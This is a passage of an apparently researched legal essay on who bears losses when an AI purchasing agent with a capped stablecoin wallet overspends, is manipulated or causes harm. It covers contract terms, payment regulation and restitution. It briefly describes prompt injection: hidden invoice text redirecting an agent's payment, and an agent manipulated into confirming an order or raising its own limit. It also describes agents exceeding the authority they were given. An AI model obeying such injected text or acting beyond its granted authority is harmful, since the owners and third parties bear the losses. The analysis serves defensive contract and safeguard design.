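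The ruling gives the argument less support than the outcome suggests. Part of it concerned venue, the requirement that a trial be held in a district with a sufficient connection to the crime. Venable's *Venue Fatal in Crypto Fraud Case* (2025) explains that prosecutors relied on a vendor's staff in Manhattan, who had helped to detect the trading, and on an investor in Poughkeepsie who had tried to withdraw tokens. The judge found that neither was essential conduct in the alleged crimes. He overturned the wire fraud conviction for lack of venue too, and because the evidence didn't show a material misrepresentation to Mango Markets. The lack of a misrepresentation to the platform doesn't establish that its users had agreed to what the defendant did.

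WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) explains that what a platform's code allows can help show whether conduct on that platform was fraudulent, because the code shapes what participants expect of one another. But the judge didn't find it relevant to the alleged manipulation of MNGO's price on other platforms, which he assessed by its effect on the wider market. The acquittal may not be final. DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg* reports that prosecutors have appealed and accuse the judge of ignoring critical evidence.

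If a civil court reasoned the same way about the firm's cap, it would treat the cap as some evidence of what sellers could expect, but give it little weight for anything that happened outside the smart account. A seller who misdescribed the shipping data in an email couldn't defend the email by saying that the payment was within the limit.

A dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, over website access rather than payments, shows another gap between technical access and permission. Perplexity's Comet browser could enter customers' password-protected Amazon accounts with their consent. Amazon sent a letter demanding that this stop, and in March 2026 a federal court in California found Amazon likely to succeed under computer-access laws, because the letter had ended any authorisation that came from the customers alone. According to Cahill, the court's injunction was later put on hold, and the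 appeal was still undecided in mid-June.

"The code allowed it" is a weak argument by itself, but it can help a seller. In the first case, an honest seller can say that the firm gave its agent a wallet, set a limit of 500 USDC and left the recipients open, so a purchase for 400 looked normal. This argument is stronger if the firm has claimed in the second case that the public cap gave sellers notice, because a seller expected to learn from the cap that 5,000 USDC was too much could also have concluded from it that 400 was fine.

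## Making the cap binding by agreement

The firm can avoid many of these disputes by having a seller accept the 500 USDC cap before the agent places any orders. Firms usually do this with a framework contract, which sets the terms for a series of later orders so that the parties don't have to negotiate each one. Default rules on who counts as having placed an order then matter much less, because the parties' agreement generally overrides them.

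*ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) offers wording that businesses can copy. It comes from a joint project between the European Law Institute (ELI), a body that drafts model rules, and UNCITRAL. Version 7, dated 28 May 2026, is a working draft that the ELI has not approved or adopted. The project runs until March 2027 and will also produce terms for consumers (European Law Institute, *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting and Digital Assistants*). A separate European Commission expert group began work in July 2026 and will help write the Commission's own model terms (European Commission, *Innovative technologies and data in contracts*). The wording may therefore change, but the firm doesn't have to wait, because the parties can agree to a contract term without new legislation.

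### What counts as an unexpected outcome

Under the ELI draft, whoever uses an automated system bears the legal effects of what it does. The parties can make an exception for an "unexpected outcome", and the draft contains three definitions of that phrase:

- **Contract parameters:** the agent acts outside the limits or purposes stated in the contract.
- **Reasonable expectation:** the agent does something that the parties could not reasonably have expected, given the kind of system it is and what the contract allows it to do.
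- **User's settings:** the agent departs from the limits or objectives that its user set in accordance with the contract.

Suppose the agent accepts an offer of satellite images for 5,000 USDC. Whether that is an unexpected outcome depends on the definition and on what else the parties wrote:

| What limits the agent | Contract parameters | Reasonable expectation | User's settings |
|---|---|---|---|
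| The contract limits *orders* to 500 USDC a day | Yes | Probably | Yes, if the firm set the agent to match |
| The contract limits *payments* to 500 USDC a day | Probably not | Doubtful | Only if the settings also limit orders |
| The contract has no figure, but the firm privately set an order limit of 500 | No | Doubtful | Probably |

A firm that copied its smart account's rule into the contract would end up in the middle row. The rule applies to payments, so an order for 5,000 USDC payable in ten daily instalments complies with it.

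The outcome of the reasonable expectation test is the hardest to predict. The seller can argue that everybody knows language models sometimes overspend, and the firm can answer that a tenfold overspend is still unexpected. Stating a number in the contract avoids that argument.

The definition based on the user's settings is risky for the seller, who may never have seen them. An owner who regretted a purchase could falsely claim that the settings had forbidden it. The draft reduces this risk by requiring each party to set its system to match the contract. If the contract allowed orders of up to 5,000 USDC, the firm probably couldn't rely on a private limit of 500.

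The firm can also be liable under the same duty. If the contract limits orders to 500 USDC but the firm enforces that limit only in its smart account, the agent can still order more. The firm could then refuse to pay for the images, but the seller could claim compensation because the firm had promised to configure its agent properly and hadn't. The firm should therefore also enforce the limit in the program that places orders.

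### Whether the firm owes the 5,000 USDC

The definition only determines whether the order was unexpected. A separate term decides what follows, and Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner provide four versions of it:

- **Option A:** The firm doesn't have to honour an unexpected order, and the term doesn't require it to give notice.
- **Option B:** The firm can promptly object that it could not reasonably have expected the order. The two parties then review it, and the firm escapes only if the seller agrees.
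- **Option C:** The firm doesn't have to honour an unexpected order, but it must promptly tell the seller that it rejects it. It can instead keep the order by promptly confirming it.
- **Option D:** The firm can reject an unexpected order by prompt notice. If it gives no notice, or gives it late, it must honour the order.

Assume that the contract limits orders to 500 USDC a day and uses the contract parameters definition, so that the 5,000 USDC order is plainly unexpected:

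| Option | The firm objects within a day | The firm is silent for a month | The firm wants the images after all |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Owes nothing | Owes nothing, unless it has used the images | The draft has no rule for this |
| B | Owes 5,000 unless the seller agrees otherwise | Owes 5,000 | The order stands |
| C | Owes nothing | Unclear | The firm confirms promptly |
| D | Owes nothing | Owes 5,000 | The firm says nothing |

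Option B gives the firm little protection because it depends on the consent of a seller who stands to lose a 5,000 USDC sale. It might work between companies that trade often and want to stay on good terms.

Option C could lead to a lawsuit because it requires prompt notice but doesn't state a penalty for failing to give it. The seller would argue that a month's silence must have some consequence. The firm would reply that option D states the consequence, so parties who chose option C must have meant to leave it out. Parties who prefer option C should add a sentence saying what happens if notice is late.

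Option A suits the firm best, but a careful seller would probably refuse it, since the seller might deliver the images and learn a month later that nobody owes payment for them. Option D seems the best compromise for a firm that watches its agent. It does let the firm delay its decision to see whether the price of similar images falls, but a short deadline limits that advantage.

The draft doesn't define "prompt". If the agent places the order on a Friday evening, the firm may not notice until Monday. The contract should state the deadline in working days and count them from when the seller's confirmation reaches a person. The firm also shouldn't rely on a refused payment to alert it, since the seller may not send an invoice for thirty days.

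Replacing the agent can remove the protection too. The draft's terms cover only "eligible" systems, which the parties can define by naming them, by setting technical or functional requirements, or by accepting any suitable system. If the contract names the firm's current agent and the firm switches to another, one version of the draft leaves the new agent outside the terms. A stricter version makes the firm honour whatever the new agent does, compensate the seller for any losses that result and, if the parties choose, give up the exception for unexpected outcomes. Owners change models often, so describing the agent by function, such as "any software that places orders from the buyer's account", is safer than naming it.

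### Who the agreement binds

The agreement binds the firm and the seller because both consented to it. If the agent orders images from a different company, the default rules on attribution apply, because that company never accepted the limit. The agreement also doesn't change what the seller owes its own suppliers. A satellite operator that took pictures for the 5,000 USDC order can still bill the seller, even if the firm has validly rejected the order. The seller may therefore want the firm to cover costs that arise before the firm objects.

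A marketplace can bring many more people under one set of terms. Each user agrees to the marketplace's rules, which can govern how the users' agents deal with one another. UNCITRAL's guide treats such rules as a valid way to agree on attribution if both users have accepted them. The firm would not have to negotiate with every seller, but it would have to accept the marketplace's wording as it stands.

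Outside a marketplace, a framework contract is rarely worth the trouble for a single purchase. The firm could sign one with each regular supplier on its allowlist and set its ordering program to allow only small orders from other suppliers.

### A cap clause in plain words

For the purchasing agent, the clause might read:

1. The buyer's software may order weather data and satellite images from the seller, up to a total of 500 USDC a day, from midnight to midnight UTC.
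2. The limit covers promises as well as payments. An order counts at its full price on the day the software places it, even if the buyer will pay in instalments. A subscription counts at the price of its whole minimum term, and orders that split one purchase count as one order.
3. A separate rule in code limits the software's payments to 500 USDC a day. The seller can read it at [contract address] on [network], under permission [identifier].
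4. If the code and this text differ, this text decides what the buyer owes.
5. The buyer need not honour an order above the limit if it objects within two working days after the seller's confirmation reaches [named person]. If it doesn't object in time, it must honour the order.
6. The limit changes only when [two named people] and the seller confirm a new figure in writing. The new figure applies only to later orders.
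7. The buyer's software cannot change this clause, give notices under it or accept other terms that conflict with it.

The limit in point 1 applies to one seller because a seller can't know what the agent has ordered elsewhere. Ten suppliers with the same clause could together bind the firm to 5,000 USDC of orders a day, so the firm needs its own program to enforce a joint total. Point 1 also lists the kinds of data the agent may buy. Without that list, the firm would have trouble disputing 400 USDC of unwanted shipping data, since the clause would seem to authorize any purchase under 500 USDC.

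Point 3 gives the network and the permission as well as the address because many accounts share one manager contract in Coinbase's design. The firm should record its approval on the blockchain before it signs the agreement, so that the seller can find the permission. If a signing service enforces the cap, the seller has to rely on the agreement's text.

The parties could reverse point 4 and let the code set the limit. UNCITRAL's Article 6 would support this in countries that have adopted it, because under that article a contract isn't invalid merely because its terms are in computer code or depend on information that changes. But if the code prevailed, a thief who raised the cap from 500 to 20,000 USDC, or an employee who typed too many zeros, would also raise the amount the agent could promise on the firm's behalf. Giving priority to the code makes more sense when the seller's software checks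 the limit before every order and nobody reads the text. Even then, the text should set a maximum that no change in the code can exceed.

Point 7 is needed because the ELI draft's definition of an agent's "actions" includes changing a contract, ending it and giving notices. Without point 7, somebody who manipulated the agent into ordering 5,000 USDC of images could also have it confirm the order or agree to a higher limit. The agent might also remove the limit by accident if it clicked "I agree" on the seller's website, where the standard terms might make customers responsible for every order from their accounts.

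A seller has reason to accept these terms because the buyer has agreed in advance that orders for the listed data, up to 500 USDC a day, are valid. The seller also has to check what the agent may do only once, rather than for each order.

### Terms that the owner doesn't write

An agent that trades will mostly meet terms written by somebody else. In June 2026 Cahill reviewed the terms of seven leading front ends for decentralised finance (DeFi), which is trading and lending through smart contracts. A front end is a website or app that prepares a transaction for the user to sign. Cahill calls the survey informal, and the sample is small, but the results suggest that few operators had AI agents in mind:

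| Subject | What the seven sets of terms contain |
|---|---|
| AI agents | One defines "AI Agent" and tries to make a person or company responsible for it |
| Automated access | At least five restrict it, some with exceptions for supported connections |
| Sharing keys and passwords | One lets users disclose private keys to "agents or subcontractors" in limited cases, at the user's risk, and the rest forbid sharing |
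| Suspension | At least six operators can suspend access |

A spending cap doesn't stop an agent from breaching any of these terms, since even a trade of 1 USDC could break a ban on bots. The operator might then suspend access while the agent has a loan open, and the firm might lose contractual protections such as a limit on its liability. One major front end requires users to agree that all trades are "solely initiated by you", which may be false if an agent chooses the trades. A session key lets the agent trade without the owner's main key, but an operator could argue that it is still a shared credential, and terms written for people may not cover this case.

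It may also be unclear whether the owner accepted the terms at all. An agent that controls a browser through code can click past a pop-up without recording it, and one that works from screenshots may miss terms that are off the screen. Cahill advises owners to log which terms their agents retrieve and accept. Such a log could hurt the owner by proving that the agent agreed to unwelcome terms, but without one the owner would have to rely on the operator's records.

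Retail trading platforms are much clearer about who bears the risk. Finder compared the disclosures of Robinhood, Public, SoFi, Coinbase and Webull, and found that all five place the risk of investment decisions on the customer. Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* states, "You assume all risk for trades executed by AI agents". This may be because customers bring agents from other companies, which Robinhood does not control, supervise or audit, according to its *Put institutional power to work*. But that doesn't explain the *Friday Agent Agreement*, which covers a test of Robinhood's own agent and still makes customers solely responsible for all activity in the account. It also warns them not to deposit more than they are prepared to lose.

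Under such terms, the customer's main protection is whatever limit the platform offers. Robinhood confines the agent's trades to a separate account, so the deposit acts as a cap. Coinbase also uses a separate account and lets customers limit the capital, the assets and the size of each trade. Finder found no mention of a separate account in Webull's disclosures, and on Webull the agent connects directly to the customer's main brokerage account.

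The disclosures leave some questions open. If a customer set a $500 trade limit and a platform fault let through a $5,000 trade, the customer could argue that the fault, not the agent's decision, caused the loss. LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026) reads Robinhood's wording as suggesting that customers are responsible even for their agents' legal violations, but points out that a contract with customers doesn't resolve the regulatory questions.

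### Card networks and the record of what the owner allowed

Card networks have begun to require something close to a cap clause. Visa's framework for agents' payments dates from 18 April 2026, according to *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026). *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, an alert from the law firm Goodwin, explains that Visa requires a company offering such payments to register with the network, authenticate the user's instruction, enforce controls that match what the user delegated, and keep records of each transaction. Mastercard's public processing rules don't mention agents, according to FBT Gibbons' *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, and the company works through products such as Agent Pay instead.

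The requirement to keep records addresses a weakness of on-chain caps. A permission on a blockchain records that the agent may spend 500 USDC a day, but not that the firm wanted weather data. Visa's rules push payment companies to save the instruction as well. PYMNTS's *Card Networks Use Trust and Identity to Build Agentic Commerce* quotes Alabede, a payments executive, on the example of a person who tells an agent to buy shoes within a price range at a particular shop. If the person later disputes the purchase, the saved instruction shows what he agreed to.

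No instruction covers everything, however. Goodwin imagines an agent that books a flight matching every stated preference but leaves the passenger only an hour to clear customs and recheck bags between flights. The passenger would say that he never agreed to an unusable ticket, even though the record would show that the agent followed its instructions. Goodwin therefore advises companies to record the amounts, the permitted merchants and the timing, along with how much discretion the agent has over matters the user didn't mention. It also recommends that when a user withdraws authority, the change take effect before the next transaction.

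These rules apply to the owner only indirectly, through the companies that take part in the network. Goodwin notes that a company can follow them and still face a customer's claim that the agent exceeded its authority. They also don't apply to stablecoin payments. FBT Gibbons explains that if the purchasing agent pays through x402, the card networks' process for reversing charges isn't available either. The firm using the agent can still copy the useful part of the rules by saving a dated copy of each version of the agent's instructions, along with the permission in force at the time.

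### When an agent meets no terms at all

An agent can trade without using a website by sending a transaction to a smart contract through a node, which is a computer connected to the blockchain. The website's terms are never displayed, and Cahill concludes that the owner typically has no contract with the website's operator. In that case, the owner isn't bound by any ban on bots in the terms, but also can't claim any remedy they would have provided.

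Other companies' terms may still apply. If a wallet app supplies the connection to the blockchain, its terms usually cover that connection. If a software developer buys the connection from a node provider, the provider's terms may bind only the developer, not the people who use the software. An owner who wants to know which terms apply therefore has to list every service the agent uses.

A cap clause doesn't work in such a trade, because a pool that swaps USDC for ether under fixed code can't process the clause, and there may be no company behind the pool to accept it. The trader also loses the website's warnings about bad prices and its requests for confirmation. The firm therefore has to use the smart account or the signing service to block anything the agent must not do there.

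## Getting a payment back

If the firm finds on Monday that its agent spent 400 USDC over the weekend on shipping data nobody asked for, it can try to recover the money. It has to act quickly, though, because a recipient can send the tokens elsewhere within seconds.

### What to do first

The firm should first revoke the agent's permission and any token approvals the agent has made, because whatever caused one bad payment may cause another.

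Next it should save the records that the blockchain doesn't keep, such as the agent's instructions, its conversation logs and the seller's web page as the agent saw it. The agent's supplier may hold some of these and delete them on a schedule. Mondaq's *Who Said ‘Buy’?*, an article for company lawyers, suggests checking in advance whether the supplier has to hand over its logs, because a dispute may depend on who can prove what the agent was allowed to do.

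Then the firm has to find out who holds the money. If the agent bought through a seller's website, this is easy. If the firm has only an address, it can follow the tokens until they reach an address belonging to an exchange. The exchange probably knows its customer's name, but may disclose it only to the police or under a court order.

Once the firm knows whom to ask, it should request a refund in writing. The message should identify the transaction, explain what went wrong and give a return address that the agent's key can't spend from, in case a thief has that key. The message is useful even if the recipient ignores it, because someone who spends money after learning it arrived by mistake has a much weaker defence in court.

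A lawsuit comes last because of its cost. If the firm has a 30 percent chance of recovering 400 USDC, its claim is worth 120 USDC before expenses, which is less than most lawyers charge for an hour. A small claims court is cheaper, but the firm still needs to know the defendant's name and address.

### When an issuer will freeze tokens

The firm can also ask the stablecoin's issuer to freeze the recipient's address. Circle's published policy for USDC allows this in two situations. Circle may freeze an address if it decides that leaving it active would threaten the security, integrity or reliability of the USDC network. It will also freeze an address to comply with the law, or with an order from a court or authority that has power over it. Buying the wrong data doesn't threaten the network, so the firm would need an order, and it would probably need one for a theft of 400 USDC too.

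Tether, which issues USDT, acts more readily. It often freezes addresses when police ask, and it can destroy frozen tokens and issue replacements. The GENIUS Act, a 2025 US statute on stablecoins, requires issuers to be technically able to freeze tokens and to obey lawful orders to do so. It takes effect by January 2027 at the latest, and it does not require issuers to freeze tokens just because a customer complains.

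A freeze in the USDC contract applies to a whole address. If the agent paid a marketplace whose address holds 80,000 USDC for hundreds of sellers, a freeze to secure 400 USDC would lock all the sellers' money, and a court might well refuse to order it. A freeze also doesn't return anything to the firm. Ether has no issuer that could freeze it, so a thief can avoid a freeze by swapping stolen USDC for ether before anybody reacts.

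### How US rules classify an agent's payment

If the firm had paid through a bank, it could ask the bank to cover the loss. The bank's duty to do so depends mainly on whether the law treats the payment as authorised. US law has different rules for consumers' bank accounts, credit cards and business transfers.

Regulation E protects consumers who make electronic payments from bank accounts, including payments by debit card. Suppose a consumer gives an agent her debit card number and tells it to spend at most $100, and it spends $400. The regulation defines an unauthorised transfer as one that somebody other than the consumer started without actual authority and from which the consumer received no benefit (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2021). The definition excludes transfers by a person to whom the consumer gave the card or code. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, *Comment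 for 1005.2 Definitions*, adds that the consumer is fully liable when that person exceeds the authority given, unless she has already told her bank that transfers by that person are no longer authorised. The consumer in the example therefore bears the full $400, despite the limit she gave the agent.

The commentary refers to relatives and co-workers, and software isn't a person. The Consumer Bankers Association (CBA) says it is uncertain how existing consumer rules apply to agents' payments. But the uncertainty may not help the consumer, because if the agent is only a tool, she started the transfer herself, and it isn't unauthorised in that case either.

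Regulation E also makes banks responsible for "incorrect" transfers, and the law firm Dickinson Bradshaw warns in *New Reg E Liability* (2026) that banks may unwittingly be insuring agents' mistakes. That reading seems strained when the bank sent the requested amount to the requested seller.

Theft is different because, under the commentary, a transfer is unauthorised if somebody obtained the card or code through fraud or robbery. This rule would probably cover a thief who tricked the agent into revealing the debit card number. It is much less clear that the rule covers a thief who persuaded the agent to pay him, since he never had the number.

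Regulation Z covers credit cards. According to the CFPB's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions*, use of a card is unauthorised only if the user has no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder receives no benefit. A cardholder who hands over a card is liable even when the user exceeds the authority given, until she notifies the issuer. If the use was unauthorised, she owes at most $50. This limit also protects businesses, although a firm that gives its employees ten or more cards from one issuer can agree to different terms.

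Credit cards also let consumers dispute the purchase itself. The CFPB's *§ 1026.13 Billing error resolution* lets a consumer dispute a charge for goods that she or her "designee" didn't accept, or that the seller didn't deliver as agreed. The issuer must receive her written notice within 60 days of sending the first statement that shows the charge. She can withhold the disputed amount while the issuer investigates, which can take up to two billing cycles but no more than 90 days.

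A claim that delivery failed should succeed if the agent ordered weather data and the seller delivered shipping data. But if the agent mistakenly ordered shipping data, the seller can reply that it delivered what the agent asked for and that the agent accepted it as the consumer's designee. Goodwin expects some consumers to claim that delivery failed when they simply dislike the agent's choice. When such a dispute succeeds, the merchant, not the card issuer, bears the loss in practice.

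Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which every state has adopted in nearly identical form, governs businesses' bank transfers. Under the Code of Virginia's *Part 2. Issue and Acceptance of Payment Order*, a payment order is authorised if the customer authorised it or is bound by it under agency law. A firm's private instruction to its agent could matter because it limits the authority the firm gave.

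However, a bank can usually treat an order as the firm's even if nobody authorised it. It can do so if the two had agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure, such as a code sent with each order, and the bank followed it in good faith. The firm can avoid this only by proving that the order came neither from somebody it had entrusted with payments nor from somebody who got access through the firm's systems. It can hardly prove this if its agent sent the order or the code leaked from its server.

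Under Article 4A, the bank can rely on the security procedure only if it also followed any recorded instruction from the customer that restricts which orders it may accept. The New York State Senate's *Section 4-A-202. Authorized and Verified Payment Orders* has the same rule. The bank can ignore an instruction that conflicts with its agreement with the customer or that arrives too late to act on. If the firm tells only its agent to stay below $500 a day, a $5,000 transfer will probably bind the firm. If the firm also gave the bank that limit and the bank accepted the order anyway, the bank would probably have to refund it.

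| Rules | Payments covered | A limit known only to the agent | What the owner can tell the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation E | Consumers' bank accounts and debit cards | Doesn't make the payment unauthorised | That the agent may no longer make transfers |
| Regulation Z | Credit cards | Doesn't make the payment unauthorised | That the agent may no longer use the card |
| Article 4A | Business transfers | Rarely matters if the bank followed the agreed procedure | Which orders it may accept, including a maximum amount |

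The firm may be able to cancel a bank transfer, but only for a short time. Its notice must reach the bank early enough for the bank to act before accepting the order. After that, the bank has to agree to the cancellation. Once the seller's bank has accepted the payment, the firm can cancel only if the order was unauthorised or involved certain mistakes, such as a duplicate, an overpayment or a payment to somebody with no right to it. By then, the firm can't cancel payment for a valid purchase just because it didn't want the data.

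The owner may also have a claim against the company that supplied the agent. Goodwin explains that the statutes don't resolve such disputes, so courts would look at what the user said, what the agent understood and what records exist. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that a New York enforcement attorney thinks AI providers should bear these losses. Making providers pay would put the cost on the party best able to improve the software, but no general rule requires it yet.

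### Whether the rules reach a wallet the owner controls

None of these rules appears to cover a payment from a smart account whose key the owner holds. Article 4A applies to payment orders, which the Delaware Code's *Article 4A. Funds Transfers* defines as instructions to a bank to pay money. A smart account calls a token contract, so no bank receives an instruction. Regulation Z applies to credit, but the firm is spending USDC it already has.

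Regulation E applies only where there is a financial institution. According to the CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs*, the term includes banks and credit unions, anybody else who holds a consumer's account, and anybody who issues a means of access and agrees to provide electronic transfers. If a consumer controls her own wallet, nobody holds it for her. The publisher of the wallet software probably isn't a financial institution, since it only supplies a program. A signing service that holds her key and agrees to make her payments fits the definition better.

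These conclusions are inferences from the definitions, and the CFPB has left the question open. In January 2025 it proposed a broader interpretation that, according to Steptoe's *CFPB Proposes Interpretive Rule on Emerging Payment Mechanisms Under Regulation E*, would have extended "financial institution", "funds" and "account" to cover digital assets used for payment. The DeFi Education Fund, an industry group, objected that the proposal was ambiguous about developers of wallets that users control themselves, and argued that Regulation E should not cover such wallets.

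The CFPB withdrew the proposal on 15 May 2025, according to its notice *Electronic Fund Transfers Through Accounts Established Primarily for Personal, Family, or Household*. NASCUS's *Summary* says the agency did so because the proposal didn't fit its current needs, priorities or objectives. That reason is not a finding that the broader interpretation was wrong. Dabertin, in *Stablecoin Payments and the EFTA*, thinks the interpretation was wrong as applied to direct transfers of stablecoins, but notes that a future administration could adopt a similar one.

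### The position in the UK

UK law offers two ways to recover a bank payment, but neither fits an agent's payment well. RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?* illustrates this with a very small business whose agent pays invoices below £1,000. A fraudster sends an invoice with hidden text that gives new bank details, and the agent sends the payment to those details.

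Under the Payment Services Regulations 2017, a bank must promptly refund a payment the customer didn't consent to. But a customer can consent in advance, and the bank can argue that this business consented when it let the agent pay invoices. The business can reply that it agreed to pay its suppliers, not anyone who could insert text into an invoice. The regulations don't settle how far such advance consent extends.

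The business could instead claim under a scheme, in force since October 2024, that reimburses consumers, charities and very small businesses that fraudsters trick into making payments. The scheme requires the fraudster to have manipulated, deceived or persuaded a "consumer", and it is unclear whether deceiving the consumer's software is enough. Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI and the rewiring of payment regulation* adds that no specific guidance covers liability for agents' payments.

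Neither route would help with the shipping data, because the firm let its agent buy data and the seller didn't deceive anybody. Both routes also depend on a payment provider that can make the refund, and a wallet the owner controls has no such provider. In the EU, a proposed Digital Fairness Act would cover consumer contracts made by AI agents. Chargeflow, which sells software for handling payment disputes, dates the proposal to 11 November 2026.

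### Money paid by mistake

If payment law gives no refund, the firm can sue the recipient for unjust enrichment. In English law, the firm must generally show that the recipient gained at its expense because of a mistake. The firm's own carelessness doesn't defeat the claim. In *Kelly v Solari* (1841), insurers who had forgotten that a life policy had lapsed could still reclaim what they had paid to the widow.

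The recipient can keep the money if it was due under a valid contract. The 400 USDC for shipping data is therefore hard to recover, because the firm is probably bound by that purchase. The firm's claim is stronger when the agent pays more than it owes. If the agent pays 400 USDC on an invoice for 40, the supplier is owed only 40, and the firm can claim the other 360. A gift is also easier to challenge than a purchase, since no contract entitled the stranger to Lobstar Wilde's whole holding.

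The firm also has to identify a mistake, which is difficult when software made the decision. English courts distinguish a mistake about existing facts from a wrong prediction. In *Dextra Bank v Bank of Jamaica* (2001), the Privy Council refused recovery partly because the bank that paid had only mispredicted what would happen. A firm that expected its agent to buy the right thing arguably made a prediction too. If the agent paid an invoice twice, the firm can point to the existing fact that it had already paid. A court would still have to decide whether an error in the agent's records counts as the firm's mistake. The firm could argue instead that it never authorised the second payment.

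An innocent recipient has to repay too, but may have a defence called change of position. Suppose the overpaid supplier honestly thinks it has had a good month and gives 250 of the 360 USDC to charity. If it would not otherwise have made the gift, it owes only the remaining 110. If it instead spent the 250 on rent that was due anyway, it still owes the full 360, because it would have had to pay the rent with its own money. If it knew about the error when it made the gift, it can't use the defence.

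A recipient may also lose protection by ignoring warning signs. In 2020 Citibank meant to send an interest payment to the lenders of Revlon, a cosmetics company, but accidentally repaid the whole loan, nearly $900 million. New York law lets a creditor keep a mistaken payment of a debt if it had no notice of the mistake. But a federal appeals court ruled for Citibank in 2022, because the loan wasn't due for another three years and a prudent lender would have asked why the money had come. A supplier that receives ten times its invoice has a similar reason to ask.

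### Claims to the tokens themselves

Unjust enrichment normally gives the firm a claim against a person for a sum of money. If that person is bankrupt, the firm may recover very little. In a property claim, the firm argues that particular tokens still belong to it, or that the holder has them on trust for it. This claim is stronger because, if it succeeds, the firm can pursue the tokens if they pass to someone else and keep them out of the holder's bankruptcy.

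English law traditionally divided personal property into things a person can physically possess and rights enforceable by legal action, such as debts. Tokens don't fit neatly into either category. The Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025 provides that a thing can be property even if it belongs to neither category. Courts had already treated bitcoin as property in several cases, so the Act mostly removes a doubt. It leaves the courts to decide which tokens qualify and who owns them.

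If a thief used the agent's key to take 400 USDC, the firm has a good basis for a property claim. The seller of the shipping data received the tokens in a genuine sale and owns them. Mistaken payments fall between these two cases, and the outcome may depend on what the recipient knows. In *Westdeutsche Landesbank v Islington* (1996), Lord Browne-Wilkinson suggested that a recipient who learns of the mistake while still holding the money may then hold it on trust for the payer. This is another reason to write to the recipient immediately.

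The firm can lose its claim to the stolen USDC if the thief passes it on, because someone who buys it in good faith and without notice of the theft can generally keep it. The firm may then claim what the thief received in exchange. If he swapped the 400 USDC for 0.1 ETH, the firm can pursue the ether.

Tracing gets harder when tokens mix. The USDC contract records only a total for each address. If the thief already had 600 USDC of his own and later sends 400 to an exchange, the blockchain doesn't show whose 400 he sent. Courts have conventions for mixed funds, but the claimant must apply them properly at every step. In *D'Aloia v Persons Unknown* (2024), the High Court accepted that USDT can be property and that an owner can trace it. The claim against an exchange still failed because the victim's evidence didn't show that his tokens had reached the exchange.

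### One purchase by three routes

Suppose the firm's agent could have spent the 400 by credit card, by US bank transfer or in USDC. The table shows who would probably bear the loss, assuming the firm has one ordinary business card and its bank followed the agreed security procedure.

| What went wrong | Credit card | Bank transfer | USDC from a smart account |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent orders shipping data, and an honest seller delivers it | Firm | Firm | Firm |
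| The agent orders weather data, and the seller sends an empty file | Seller, if the card network reverses the charge | Firm, unless the seller repays | Firm, unless the seller repays |
| A thief steals the agent's credentials from the firm's server and spends 400 | Card issuer or merchant, apart from at most $50 | Firm, unless it recovers from the thief | Firm, unless it recovers from the thief |

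No route for recovering a payment protects the firm when its own agent makes a bad choice. A consumer would be in much the same position, though she could try a billing dispute if she paid by credit card. Against a dishonest seller or a thief, a card protects the firm better than USDC does, and the advantage grows with the amount. If a thief spent $5,000 by card, the firm would still owe at most $50. With USDC, the spending cap has to limit the loss instead, and a cap of 500 USDC a day would let the thief take ten times as much, or more if the theft continued past midnight.

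A firm could have its agent pay unfamiliar sellers by card and use USDC with suppliers it trusts to give refunds. This doesn't work for sellers who accept only stablecoins, or for payments of a few cents, where card fees could exceed the price. For those payments, the firm could give the agent a much smaller allowance.

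## Who pays when harm to others exceeds the cap

An agent can also harm people it never paid, and the cost of that harm may have nothing to do with the amount it spent. Suppose the firm's agent does three things in one week, all within its cap of 500 USDC a day:

1. It pays 40 USDC for a drone to photograph a field but gives the pilot the wrong coordinates, and the drone crashes into a stranger's greenhouse.
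2. It buys 2 USDC of faulty data and posts a false storm warning on the firm's website. A fruit grower who reads the warning picks his crop too early and sells it at a loss.
3. It spends 400 USDC on a thinly traded token and pushes up the price. A lending program that relies on this price then liquidates the loans of people who had borrowed the token.

Suppose strangers lose 20,000 USDC each time. The smart account has released only 442 USDC, as designed. But the cap limits only what the agent's key can move, so a court can still order the firm to pay damages from its bank account or other assets. Whether a court would do so depends mainly on tort law, which covers harm between people who have no contract with each other.

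### The UK statement on liability for AI harms

On 7 July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), a group chaired by the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos and supported by the Ministry of Justice, published a legal statement on unintended harm from AI under English private law. Lavy, Munden and colleagues drafted it. The statement is not law, but courts will probably find it persuasive, according to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026). English judges have adopted the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts (Legal IT Insider, *AI liability clarified?*). No court appears to have applied negligence to an AI failure yet, according to a passage quoted in the Law Gazette, so for now the statement is a prediction of how courts would rule.

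The UKJT concludes that English law can handle most AI harms through its existing rules on contract and negligence. It starts from the principle that software isn't a legal person. Whittaker explains in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that an employer who did nothing wrong may still have to pay for an employee's wrongdoing, but nobody is liable in this way for an AI system. A claimant therefore usually has to show that a person or company was careless, for example in choosing, instructing or supervising the agent.

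According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, a claimant in negligence must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care and fell below the standard of a reasonable person in its position. The claimant must also prove that this failure caused the loss and that the loss was sufficiently foreseeable.

The greenhouse owner has a good claim if the firm was careless. The firm can't avoid liability by showing that the agent chose the coordinates itself. According to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), the taskforce thinks it "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable for harm its AI causes autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. A wrong coordinate is an ordinary error, so the firm would struggle to argue that it was unforeseeable.

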